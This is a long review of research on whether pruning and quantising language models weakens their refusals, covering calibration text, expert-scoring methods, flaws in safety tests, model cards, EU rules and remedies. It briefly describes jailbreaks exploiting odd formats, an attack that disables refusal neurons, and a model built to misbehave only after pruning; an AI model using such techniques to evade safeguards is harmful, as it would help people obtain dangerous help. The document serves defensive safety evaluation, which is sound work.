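Developers have good reasons to use narrow calibration text. *OMP-MoE* (2026) reports that Qwen3-30B scored 89.8% on school maths problems with half its experts removed, compared with 89.1% for the full model. The calibration text was 64 passages of maths.

Changing the calibration text can also reduce the damage that pruning does to a model's abilities. Von Rad and colleagues used SparseGPT to remove half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, calibrating once on web pages and once on a mixture of maths problems and science questions. The original model scored 76.8% on school maths problems. The pruned model scored 36.9% with the web pages and 55.0% with the mixture, so the switch recovered almost half of the loss. The score for broad knowledge also rose, from 48.3% to 56.9%.

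These gains probably overstate the method's benefit, because the mixture included training examples from the same collection as the maths test. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the switch raised the score on harder maths problems from 43.2% to 59.0% but lowered a common-sense score from 75.4% to 71.1%. The new text did not significantly improve reasoning in quantised models. Von Rad and colleagues tested only reasoning and knowledge in this experiment, so the results don't show whether the switch also weakened refusals.

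A similar effect appears in models that process images. *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pruned model that did badly on charts because its calibration data was mostly ordinary photographs. Calibrating on a more mixed set raised its chart score by 13.9 points.

*GLM-5.3-Flash-REAP-250B-A18B*, OpenMOSE's download page for a pruned version of a 321-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reports the most striking losses. The original has 288 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. When OpenMOSE first ran REAP on multilingual chat and kept 224 experts per layer, the model lost most of its coding ability. A version that kept 208 experts, chosen using only code, could still program but lost its ability to use Japanese. No Japanese text had reached the experts that specialised in it, so REAP scored them close to zero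 and deleted them.

With 224 experts kept per layer, the chat and code selections were 88% the same. Only about 27 experts per layer differed, yet the model pruned using the chat ranking could barely code. Using more chat text did not help, since eight times as much changed only 8% of the selection.

OpenMOSE solved the problem by scoring the experts on chat and code separately and giving each expert the better of its two ranks. It deleted only experts that ranked low on both. The released model keeps 228 experts per layer and is usable for coding, chat and Japanese, according to the developer's own informal tests, which did not cover refusals. The page advises adding a separate calibration set for every ability that must survive, and a developer could treat refusals as one of them. In the invented layer, D would rank first on a set of only refusals, so this method would keep it regardless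 of how much it was used for routine coding.

Each added set leaves the developer fewer experts to delete. Together, the top 224 experts for chat and the top 224 for code already include about 251 different experts per layer.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues argue in *Mosaic Pruning* (2025) that general text has a similar weakness. A method that tries to reproduce a layer's output on ordinary web pages favours experts that are moderately useful everywhere and discards specialists that such text seldom activates. The pruned model then does badly at maths or programming, which they call "functional collapse".

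Their method starts with a deliberately varied calibration set and sorts its tokens into clusters. It measures how well each expert does on each cluster, groups experts with similar strengths, and keeps one from each group. It also keeps a core of generalists. Within a group, it gives priority to the expert whose activity is most concentrated on a few tokens. When they cut Mixtral from eight experts per layer to four, it averaged 69.0% on seven general tests, compared with 62.4% for the method they criticise and 75.5% for the full model. They report an average gain of 8.92% on specialised tasks.

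This comparison changes the selection rule as well as the calibration text, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from the text. The new rule also doesn't automatically protect refusals, because a group of refusal experts would stand out only if the calibration set contained enough harmful requests to form a cluster.

### English text for seven languages

Salim and colleagues found much less sensitivity to calibration data when they pruned gpt-oss-20b. They chose which experts to remove using only English text, then tested the model in English, Arabic, German, French, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. At moderate levels of pruning, English calibration text remained competitive in all seven languages. When they removed more experts, the mismatch between calibration and test languages began to matter, and scores fell faster.

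The subject of the calibration text made only a modest difference. The model scored 40.8% on one maths test and 58.5% on broad knowledge when pruned using competition maths, and 38.9% and 61.7% when pruned using web pages. Both versions beat the original, which scored 36.5% and 56.3%. Pruning is unlikely to have made the model more knowledgeable, so the tests may have understated what the original could do, and they may have missed some damage from pruning for the same reason.

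OpenMOSE's model lost its Japanese after a cut of only 28%. Salim and colleagues used a different rule, which selects the set of experts that best reproduces each layer's output, but an expert that English never activates would look useless under that rule too. A likelier explanation is that gpt-oss-20b has no experts that serve only one language. It has 32 experts per layer, compared with 288 in the model OpenMOSE pruned, and OpenAI trained it with a strong penalty for uneven use. The tests also differed. Salim and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, while OpenMOSE noticed that the model could no longer produce Japanese.

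Further training can also make the choice of calibration text matter less. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) selects eight experts per layer and builds an ordinary model without a router from them. Using calibration text on a different subject changed 22–30% of the selected experts. Yet when about a quarter of the selection changed, final accuracy changed by only 1.0–1.6 points.

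Refusals will survive moderate pruning calibrated on coding text if they behave like the languages in gpt-oss-20b, but pruning with the same text will delete them if they behave like Japanese in OpenMOSE's model. The outcome probably depends on how far a model concentrates its refusals in specialised experts.

### Refusals with and without examples

Chhabra and Khalili came closest to testing the idea directly. Their pruned Llama-2 resisted adversarial text better when it was calibrated on examples of refusals than when it was calibrated on general instructions.

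This supports the theory, but the experiment replaced the entire calibration set. The safer version was pruned without any ordinary instructions, which no company would want for a working product. The refusal examples and test requests also both came from AdvBench, so the protection may be weaker against other kinds of harmful requests.

Another result suggests that even calibrating on ordinary text partly protects refusals. In Llama-2, Wanda calibrated on general instructions preserved far more refusals than deleting the smallest weights, which requires no calibration data. Calibrating on those instructions didn't directly favor weights that support refusals, but many of the weights it protected must have been useful for refusing.

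The same calibration text can also affect two models very differently. Von Rad and colleagues used Wanda, calibrated on web pages, to remove half the weights from each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Llama kept all of its original safety score, while Qwen kept 77%. The score combines resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of harmful requests and avoidance of over-refusal.

Adding harmful requests to the calibration data does not guarantee that pruning preserves refusals. Dhoka and colleagues included safety examples in their calibration data, and refusals still fell in all four models they pruned.

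### RAZOR's measure of damage

*RAZOR*, by two researchers at Tencent, measures how pruning changes mixture-of-experts models on safety text that was missing from the calibration data. It also proposes a new score for experts, because the size of an expert's output can be a poor guide to how much deleting it harms the model.

Suppose three experts with equal weights produce the outputs 8, 3 and 10, so the layer's output is their average, 7. Removing the expert that produced the 8 changes the average by only 0.5, while removing the one that produced the 3 changes it by 2. REAP would still remove the expert that produced the 3, because its output is smallest. If the third output were −10 instead of 10, that would be the right choice. The sizes are the same in both cases, so a score based on size would select the same expert for removal.

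RAZOR calculates the change itself, including the effect of the expert that the router promotes as a replacement:

damage = ‖w_i (f_i − c) − w_r (f_r − c)‖ / (1 − w_i + w_r)

Here c is the layer's original output, f_i and w_i are the deleted expert's output and router weight, and f_r and w_r are the replacement's. The damage is small if the deleted expert's output was close to the layer's original output, or if the replacement pushes the output in a similar direction. The formula is exact for one token and one deletion, with the layer's input held fixed. It becomes an approximation when a developer deletes many experts at once, partly because the replacement may also be deleted.

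RAZOR scores an expert by squaring the damage for each token the expert handles, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Like REAP, it does not lower an expert's score for being rarely used. Squaring also gives more weight to occasional severe damage. In the invented layer, suppose the developer had added only ten refusal tokens. D's average contribution would be 0.55, below C's 0.8, so REAP would delete D. The square-root rule, applied to the same contributions, would give D a score of 0.95. C would still score 0.8 if it contributed equally to every token, so this rule would delete C and keep D.

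RAZOR preserved ordinary abilities better than REAP. With half its experts removed, Qwen3.6-35B averaged 58.7% on nine tasks with RAZOR and 55.7% with REAP, compared with 61.6% for the full model. But neither rule can protect an ability that the calibration text doesn't exercise, and the RAZOR paper states this limitation of its own method.

### Drift on safety text

The calibration set for RAZOR has 2,048 examples covering code, maths, science, instructions, tool use and general knowledge. To see how far the pruned models had drifted from the originals, the researchers compared their predictions on eight kinds of text. Four were similar to the calibration text. The other four, which the calibration set did not cover, were chat, creative writing, database queries and safety, the last consisting of conversations with safe answers. For each token of an answer, they calculated

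drift = Σ q(v) · log(q(v) / p(v))

where p(v) is the probability the original model gives to v as the next token, q(v) is the pruned model's probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Identical predictions give a drift of zero.

With half the experts deleted, drift was 2.1 to 3.0 times as large on the four kinds of text missing from calibration as on the four it covered. This fits the calibration argument, but the figures average safety text with three other kinds, and some of the gap may have another cause. Creative writing, for example, leaves much more room for disagreement about the next word than maths does. A second set of pruned models, calibrated with safety text, would have shown how much of the drift on safety text came from leaving it out of calibration.

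According to the paper, a pruned model that agrees with the original on safety-related inputs is not necessarily safe. One reason is that the comparison supplies the safe answer word by word and the pruned model only has to predict the next word, so it can agree with the original on an answer it might never have started on its own.

A pruned model could stop refusing half of all harmful requests and still have a low average drift. Suppose a refusal is 200 tokens long, and the original model has a 98% chance of opening with a refusal and a 2% chance of opening with help, while the pruned model is equally likely to do either. The drift on that first token is about 1.27. If the two models agree on everything after it, the average over the whole answer is only 0.006, far below the 0.44 average across all eight kinds of text for Qwen3.6-35B after RAZOR deleted half its experts.

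### The missing experiment

A search found no study that varies only the refusal examples in the calibration text. Methods built to protect refusals, such as the one in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025), don't isolate the effect of these examples because they also change how the pruning works.

In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could prune one coding model several times with the same method, replacing 0%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the calibration text with harmful requests and refusals. They would need a second series with the same amounts of harmless requests and helpful answers, since any conversation might protect refusals better than code does. They would also have to test every version on harmless requests to check for over-refusal.

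Computing costs are unlikely to be the obstacle. OpenMOSE saved the expert scores from each calibration set and could then produce a new pruned model in a few minutes without a GPU. But the researchers would have to repeat each condition with different samples of text, because the selection of experts varies by chance. In *RAZOR*'s tests of REAP on Qwen3.6-35B, with half the experts deleted, the selections from two separate samples of about 65,500 tokens overlapped by only 89.5%. With about a million tokens per sample, the overlap rose to 96%.

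## Whether tests show that safeguards survived pruning

Nobody can yet predict from the calibration text whether a pruned model will still refuse harmful requests, so a company has to test the model after pruning. It will already have tested the model on its main job, and it could skip a separate safeguard test if good scores on that job reliably meant the safeguards were intact.

### Retained ability and retained safety

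Von Rad and colleagues checked this for 17 compressed models, nine from Llama-3.1-8B and eight from Qwen-2.5-7B. They pruned each original with Wanda and with SparseGPT, once by removing weights at scattered positions and once by removing two of every four consecutive weights. They also quantised each original with AWQ and GPTQ, which store weights at 4 bits, and with SmoothQuant at 8 bits. The other three are public models that earlier teams distilled from the originals.

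The ability tests covered knowledge, reasoning, languages and following instructions. Von Rad and colleagues measured reliability with 30 datasets that scored truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness (coping with noisy or unfamiliar input). They ranked the 17 models by how much ability they had kept and by how much of each reliability quality they had kept, and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation with retained ability was between 0.73 and 0.90 for truthfulness, robustness and ethics, 0.36 for fairness, 0.33 for privacy, and −0.04 for safety. Von Rad and colleagues conclude that developers can't infer safety from accuracy and have to test it directly.

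The safety score is an average of three retention figures:

safety = (100 / 3) · (J′/J + M′/M + X′/X)

J is the share of jailbreaks that the original model resists, M is the share of plainly harmful "misuse" requests it refuses, and X is the share of harmless but harmful-sounding requests it answers. J′, M′ and X′ are the same shares for the compressed model. The table gives all results in per cent. Retained ability is the average of the four published ability scores.

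| Version | Ability retained | Safety retained | Misuse refused | Harmless requests answered | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 57.0 | 87.0 |
| Wanda, scattered | 66 | 100.7 | 77.9 | 61.5 | 91.0 |
| Wanda, two in four | 47 | 95.7 | 59.5 | 65.0 | 91.0 |
| SparseGPT, scattered | 74 | 100.9 | 80.1 | 63.0 | 87.1 |
| SparseGPT, two in four | 52 | 99.1 | 68.3 | 65.0 | 91.0 |
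| AWQ | 96 | 98.0 | 87.1 | 59.5 | 77.9 |
| GPTQ | 90 | 84.4 | 88.7 | 62.0 | 37.0 |
| SmoothQuant | 91 | 101.9 | 87.3 | 56.5 | 92.4 |
| Distilled, fewer layers | 64 | 86.4 | 36.0 | 66.5 | 87.9 |
| Distilled, narrower layers | 67 | 84.2 | 35.6 | 63.0 | 87.9 |
| **Qwen-2.5-7B** | 100 | 100 | 91.0 | 54.0 | 87.0 |
| Wanda, scattered | 87 | 76.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 35.0 |
| Wanda, two in four | 67 | 89.3 | 83.8 | 44.0 | 81.9 |
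| SparseGPT, scattered | 83 | 78.3 | 81.9 | 56.5 | 35.0 |
| SparseGPT, two in four | 67 | 92.3 | 79.4 | 51.5 | 81.9 |
| AWQ | 99 | 93.1 | 89.4 | 49.5 | 77.9 |
| GPTQ | 96 | 86.8 | 87.9 | 51.5 | 59.5 |
| SmoothQuant | 96 | 96.3 | 89.6 | 53.5 | 79.5 |
| Distilled | 84 | 71.9 | 81.2 | 46.5 | 35.0 |

### Losses that cancel out

After Wanda removed half the weights at scattered positions, Llama kept 100.67% of its safety score and Qwen kept 76.67%. Llama refused only 78% of misuse requests, down from 87%, but its average score did not fall because it also answered more of the harmless requests and resisted slightly more jailbreaks.

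This is likely to happen whenever a model becomes less willing to refuse requests of any kind, because it then does worse on misuse and better on harmless requests. When the rank correlation with retained ability is calculated from the published figures for each measure separately, it is about 0.83 for refusing misuse and about −0.6 for answering harmless requests. So the models that lost more ability generally refused less misuse, and the correlation of −0.04 comes from combining three measures that change in different ways. All 17 versions come from only two original models, so none of these correlations is a safe guide to other models.

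Even a correlation of 0.83 doesn't make ability a good substitute for a safety test. The distilled Llama with narrower layers kept 67% of the original's ability, and the Llama with scattered Wanda pruning kept 66%. Yet the distilled model refused only 36% of misuse requests, while the Wanda-pruned model refused 78%. The distilled model also kept 95% of the original's knowledge score, so a developer who tested only knowledge would have missed its low refusal rate.

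The two refusal rates are more informative when combined into d′, which measures how well a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. When Wanda zeroes weights at scattered positions, Llama's d′ falls from about 1.3 to 1.1, and Qwen's falls from about 1.4 to 1.1. With the two-in-four pattern, Llama's falls to 0.6 and Qwen's to 0.8. These estimates are rough because the harmful and harmless requests come from different collections, but by this measure Wanda damaged both models, and the two-in-four pattern did more damage.

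The jailbreak results need particular caution. The 19 scores include only 11 different values, and seven of those match misuse scores to two decimal places. Before pruning, Llama scores 86.97% on both tests, and Qwen also scores 86.97% on the jailbreak test. With 1,300 jailbreak prompts, this many matches are very unlikely to occur by chance, and someone may have copied figures into the wrong places. The contrast between Llama and Qwen depends heavily on these scores. Without them, Llama keeps 99% of its safety score after scattered Wanda pruning and Qwen keeps 95%.

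### When a model is too damaged to do harm

Pruning Qwen in the two-in-four pattern hurt its abilities much more than scattered pruning did, but led to higher safety scores (89% against 77% with Wanda, and 92% against 78% with SparseGPT). The higher scores come entirely from the jailbreak results. Many jailbreaks depend on the model following an odd instruction, such as replacing letters with digits, and a badly damaged model may be unable to do that. The test then counts the lack of a harmful answer as safe behaviour.

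That explanation is plausible, but the jailbreak figures may be wrong. On the other two parts of the score, the two-in-four version kept 87% and the scattered version 95%, as expected from the damage to their abilities.

One fairness test pushes a model to prefer one social group over another, and the model scores well by not doing so. The original Llama scored 0%, but after two-in-four pruning it scored 44% with Wanda and 39% with SparseGPT. Von Rad and colleagues attribute the improvement to the pruned models following instructions less well. They are probably right, since pruning would not have taught the models to be fair. The same weakness can also lower a model's score, and the researchers use it to explain the distilled Qwen's fall from 43% to less than 2% on a privacy test.

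For harmful requests, a tester can separate a model's willingness from its competence:

harmful help = share of requests attempted × share of attempts that are useful

Suppose the original model attempts 20% of harmful requests and 90% of its attempts are useful, so it gives useful help with 18% of them. A pruned model attempts 60%, but only 20% of its attempts are useful, so it helps with 12%. The pruned model would score as safer on a test that counts only useful answers, even though it refuses half as often. If further training made its attempts as useful as the original's, it would help with 54%.

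To measure both factors, testers need to label each answer as a refusal, a useful answer or a failed attempt, because a yes-or-no label for harm puts refusals and failed attempts in the same category. They also need to test the model on harmless tasks of the same kind and difficulty. If a pruned model gives good instructions for a safe chemical procedure and refuses to give them for a dangerous one, its refusals are working. If it writes nonsense in response to both, the test shows that it is bad at chemistry, but not whether its safeguards survived.

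Testers can also put a harmless question inside each jailbreak to check whether the model follows the strange format. If it doesn't, the jailbreak result can't show whether the model would resist the attack. Repeating the harmful requests after briefly training the model on harmless data would show how much of its apparent safety depended on damage that a customer might repair.

### The same question for quantised models

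Quantised models also provide evidence that quality and refusals don't always change together. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 45 quantised versions of six models, the largest with about 7 billion weights. Eleven versions used AWQ or GPTQ. The other 34 used GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, with between about 8 and 2 bits per weight.

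Kadadekar looked for versions that a company might approve by mistake. He called a version a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than two percentage points while its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least ten. Nine of the 45 versions met this definition, including seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions.

| Model | Quantisation | Change in quality, points | Change in refusals, points |
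|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, about 2 bits | +2.4 | −12.3 |

The relationship between quality and safety also differed from model to model. Kadadekar paired every quality measure with every safety measure. In each of the 36 pairs, the two measures rose and fell together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others, so a rule that worked for one model could have misled a developer about another.

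The study is weaker evidence about abilities than the title suggests. The quality figures in the table come from BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Quantisation is unlikely to have improved a one-billion-weight model by eight points, so BERTScore probably missed some of the damage. A developer who tested the same model on maths or code might have noticed a problem. The results do show that text similarity is a poor basis for approving a compressed model.

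Tests disagree on whether 4-bit quantisation preserves refusals. In von Rad and colleagues' tests, AWQ barely changed how often Llama and Qwen refused misuse, but in Kadadekar's, the smallest Llama lost most of its refusals after AWQ. The number of bits can't be the whole explanation, because the common 4-bit GGUF versions changed refusal rates by at most 2.7 points, according to an automatic judge. Model size, the quantisation method and the choice of test could all matter.

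Kadadekar also tried to identify the dangerous versions without relying on their answers. The refusal direction stayed almost the same (cosine similarity above 0.97) in every AWQ and GPTQ version he examined, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Changes in the wording of refusals were more useful, because as refusals became rarer, the remaining ones tended to open in more varied ways. A score based on four such features flagged all nine hidden dangers and one near miss, and cleared 23 of the 45 versions. But he had chosen the features and thresholds using the same 45 versions, and a developer would have to do most of a direct safety test to calculate the score, since it requires the model's answers to harmful requests.

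### Phrase lists and automatic judges

A safety test usually produces too many answers for people to read, so researchers search them for stock refusal phrases or have another model grade them. The choice of method can affect the measured refusal rate more than compression does. Kadadekar's phrase matching and automatic judge gave refusal rates that differed by 65 percentage points for a 4-bit version of Mistral-7B.

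Phrase matching misses some refusals, about one in eight in Dhoka and colleagues' tests, and wrongly counts an answer as a refusal if the model apologises and then helps. Pruning can make both errors more common by changing how a model writes.

Automatic judges take more of an answer's meaning into account, but they are also unreliable on the hardest cases. Von Rad and colleagues used a small classifier to detect harmful answers, and its labels matched their own on 91 of 100 answers. It matched all 13 of their labels for answers to misuse requests, but only 8 of 13 (62%) for answers to jailbreaks. With so few examples, the true agreement rate on jailbreaks could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 82%.

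The overall figure of 91% sounds better than it is. When most answers are harmless, two graders will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The classifier's kappa was 0.71, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 69% of the answers. GPT-4o, which graded some of the other reliability tests, had 97% agreement and a kappa of 0.96.

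Von Rad and colleagues argue that the classifier's errors matter less for comparisons between models, because the same classifier graded them all. That holds only if it makes the same errors on each model's answers. Let r be the true share of harmful answers, a the share of those that the judge catches, and b the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Then

measured share = r · a + (1 − r) · b

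Suppose 10% of answers are harmful both before and after pruning, and the judge catches 90% of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the original model's harmless answers, it will report that 13.5% of the original's answers are harmful. If the pruned model writes more clumsily and the judge wrongly flags 15% of its harmless answers, the figure rises to 22.5%. The test would show a nine-point increase in harmful answers even though the true rate had not changed. A judge that mistakes garbled but harmful answers for harmless ones would instead make the pruned model look safer than it is.

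A second judge helps detect such problems. Kadadekar's main judge was a Google model with 12 billion weights, and he had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 answers. The two judges agreed on 90% of these answers, with rates of 98% for bias, 91% for refusals, 86% for jailbreaks and 74% for truthfulness. Claude was stricter about harmful answers that came with a disclaimer. Kadadekar reports that all nine hidden dangers remained under Claude's labels. However, two models can make the same mistakes, and he had no human labels to check them against.

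His list of hidden dangers may still depend partly on phrase matching. Its largest losses for AWQ, GPTQ and 3-bit GGUF exceed the largest changes his main judge recorded for those methods (for GPTQ, 68 points against 51), so the figures probably come from phrase matching. By the judge's labels, no 3-bit version changed by more than 8.2 points, so the one 3-bit version on the list would fall below the ten-point threshold. The largest losses on the list would be well above the threshold by either measure.

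Even with a perfect judge, the number of test requests limits how precisely a test can measure a change in refusals. If two models each refuse about 90% of 100 requests, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly eight points. With 1,000 requests, it is under three points. Giving both models the same requests and comparing their responses to each one can narrow this margin. Several of the studies described earlier used about 100 harmful requests, which is enough to detect a collapse in refusals but not to rule out a moderate loss.

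### What the makers of pruned models publish

*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone can build a model that misbehaves only after pruning, so a company must test the version it ships, not just the original. There is little public evidence of such testing. Developers usually describe a downloadable model on a page called a model card, which gives its size, uses and test scores.

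Cerebras deleted 30% of the experts from MiniMax-M2, which reduced it from 230 billion weights to 162 billion. The model card, *MiniMax-M2-REAP-162B-A10B*, compares the pruned model with the original on eight tests of coding, maths and tool use, and also gives scores for versions with 25% and 40% of the experts removed. Cerebras describes the 30% version as keeping "all core functionalities", but the card gives no refusal rate, jailbreak result or other safety score for any version.

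Another model card, for Cerebras' *GLM-4.5-Air-REAP-82B-A12B*, lists 14 scores for a model that lost a quarter of its experts, and again all of them are for coding, reasoning or tool use. Cerebras calibrated the pruning on the same kind of coding and tool-use text it used for its pruned Qwen3-Coder models. It therefore chose which experts to remove without any text meant to exercise refusals, and it published no test that could show whether refusals had suffered. The score table for its smaller Qwen3-Coder model also covers only coding and tool use.

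NVIDIA trained its own 12-billion-weight model on instructions and human preferences, then pruned it to 9 billion weights and distilled it. Any refusals the model had learned before pruning had to survive both steps. In the model card for the result, Nemotron Nano 9B v2, NVIDIA (2025) compares it with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on eight tests of ability. The score table omits the 12-billion-weight original, so readers can't calculate how much ability the model kept, let alone how much safety. NVIDIA refers readers to separate pages on safety and bias, and asks developers to make sure that the model suits their industry and to deal with unforeseen misuse.

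Hobbyists and small teams also publish pruned models, often with fewer resources for testing. The card for *KAT Coder V2.5 Dev REAP 50 NVFP4A16*, a pruned coding model, lists the lack of any comparison with the unpruned model as a limitation. The model's score for fixing software bugs is also hard to interpret, because 17 of its 50 attempts failed only because they ran out of room for text. OpenMOSE's card for its pruned GLM-5.3-Flash has sections on how closely the model matches the original and on its limitations, but none on safety.

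A company that published no safety score may have run safety tests privately, or relied on filters in its own service. But someone who downloads the weights can't use unpublished results. These few model cards are not a representative sample, although they include releases from two large chip companies that could afford safety tests.

### What EU law asks of someone who prunes a model

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the European market under its own name. Providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026.

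The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat some companies that modify someone else's model as providers. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' main indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as training the original model.

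Pruning comes nowhere near that threshold. Running text through a model takes about

operations = 2 × weights used per token × tokens

Processing a million tokens of calibration text with Qwen3-Coder, which uses 35 billion weights per token, would take about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations. The Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. Even for a model trained with just over that many, this calibration would use about two millionths of the operations needed to make the modifier a provider.

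Even when pruning is followed by a training run, the compute used rarely reaches a third of what it took to train the original model. NVIDIA reports 7.72 × 10²¹ operations for pruning and distilling Nemotron Nano, compared with about 1.52 × 10²⁴ for training the original. That is about 0.5%, so another company could have done the same work 65 times and still used less than a third of the original compute.

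The threshold measures computation, which is a poor guide to the effect of pruning. For example, pruning DeepSeek-R1 for code removed much of its science knowledge without any training. A lawyer could argue that this is a significant change in capabilities, however little computation it took. The one-third rule is only an indicator, and the European Commission acknowledges that its guidelines aren't binding and that each case needs its own assessment. Still, it expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional cases.

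A modifier that did cross the threshold would only have to document its changes and any new training data, not the whole model. So the ordinary rules for general-purpose models would not require a company that prunes an open-weight model to measure the model's refusals, although the company may have other duties under the Act for the product it builds.

The rules differ for a company that prunes its own model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that the one-third rule applies only to outside modifiers. A provider's own changes remain part of the original model's lifecycle, so the provider's existing duties continue. Those duties include safety testing only if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate others. Providers of systemic-risk models must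 evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Nemotron Nano's training computation was about 15% of the 10²⁵ threshold, so the Act does not presume that it poses systemic risk.

Companies can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply. The European Commission describes one of its three chapters, on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), as relevant only to the few providers of models with systemic risk. Providers who follow that chapter must assess risks throughout a model's life and run lighter evaluations at points they define in advance, such as stages of development or changes in computation. They must also review their safety procedures if they have reason to believe these have become inadequate, for example because safeguards have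 become materially less effective or the model's capabilities or tendencies have materially changed.

A provider that prunes such a model could easily make pruning one of those points. However, the code lets the provider reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is "still appropriate", and the provider might argue that the full model's assessment covers the pruned version because it is smaller and generally weaker. That argument would be wrong about refusals. In von Rad and colleagues' tests, both distilled versions of Llama were smaller and weaker than the original and refused less than half as many misuse requests.

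## Whether safeguards can be kept or restored cheaply

If tests show that pruning has weakened a model's refusals, the company can repair the pruned model or run a separate filter alongside it. It could also prepare the model before pruning or change the pruning method. Most of these remedies need little computation, but researchers have tried only some of them on pruned models.

### Spreading refusals out before pruning

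If a model's refusals depend on a few neurons, pruning those neurons could make it stop refusing. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) train models to depend less on such neurons. They first identify the neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless requests with similar wording. They then fine-tune the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one not, while switching off these neurons in five stages, starting with the most important. By the last stage, the model has to refuse without any of them. After training, they switch all the neurons back on.

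The training method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

loss = −log σ(β · [log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad))])

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and p₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original gives to the same answer. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the model favours the good answer more strongly than the original did. The developer has to keep both models in memory.

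Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested four models with 2 to 8 billion weights against an attack that disables the neurons a model uses to refuse. They scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). Training lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 0.81 to 0.11, and the other three models' scores from 0.71–0.79 to 0.13–0.33. It also made the models more resistant to ordinary jailbreaks. Across ten ways of rewording harmful requests, their average compliance rates fell from 42–69% to 13–33%.

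Over-refusal hardly changed. The four models refused between 1% and 4% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, compared with 2% to 5% before. This test may be too easy, because the training data included other prompts from the same collection.

Switching off the neurons mattered more than the extra safety training. When Dashtbani and Dmitrienko gave Gemma-2-2B the same training but left every neuron on, its score under the attack fell from 0.71 to 0.52. The full method lowered it to 0.23, while switching off random neurons lowered it only to 0.50.

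None of the models was pruned to save money. Unlike the attack, such pruning doesn't target the neurons behind refusals. If it removes half of a model's neurons without regard to refusals, it will remove about half of the neurons used for refusals, however many there are. Spreading refusals across more neurons makes this loss more predictable but no smaller on average. A model trained to refuse with parts missing may still refuse more reliably after pruning. Researchers could check by using Wanda to prune versions of Llama-3-8B with and without this training, then comparing their refusals.

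### Protecting refusals during pruning

*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* builds the protection into the pruning itself. In dynamic pruning, the software decides afresh for each batch of prompts which channels (inputs to a grid of weights) to skip. It first runs a few of the tokens a few layers ahead as a probe. It then compares the probe's activity with stored records of the model's activity on harmful and harmless prompts:

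difference = Σ p · log(p / q_harmful) − Σ p · log(p / q_harmless)

Here p is each channel's share of the probe's activity, and q_harmful and q_harmless are its shares in the two records. Each sum is small when the patterns match, so a low difference means that the batch resembles harmful prompts. The software then reserves places for the channels that were most active on harmful prompts, on the assumption that these include the ones behind refusals. (The paper prints the condition the other way round, presumably by mistake.)

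At a pruning ratio of 0.3, the software keeps 70% of the channels in each grid it prunes. If a batch looks harmful, it reserves 30% of all channels for protection and chooses the other 40% by a score that, like Wanda's, combines the size of weights and inputs. If the batch looks harmless, it chooses all 70% by that score.

The paper gives two sets of results for Llama-2-7B Chat at this ratio. Accuracy here measures how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, and all figures are relative to the unpruned model, which counts as perfect. In the text, accuracy is 0.741 with protection and 0.575 without, and the model lets through 21.6% of harmful requests with protection and 35.3% without. The results table has the same accuracy with protection but 0.624 without, and the shares of harmful requests let through are 25.4% and 31.3%. Depending on which set is used, protection recovered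 only 31% or 39% of the accuracy lost to pruning. In Qwen2.5-14B, it reduced the share of harmful requests let through from 16.9% to 9.2%.

The stored records and the test prompts came from the same collection, so the software might miss harmful requests written in another style. The method saves computation, but it doesn't save memory or make the model file smaller, because the next batch may need the channels that the current one skips.

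SafeStart, a remedy from Potraghloo and colleagues for models that skip experts to save time, has the same limitation. It runs all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, then switches to fewer. In the three models that had become less safe under a jailbreak, skipping experts had raised the rate of harmful answers by 6.6 to 18.4 percentage points. With SafeStart, the change was between −0.6 and +1.3 points. The models kept at least 85% of the gain in speed when serving 8 or 32 requests at once.

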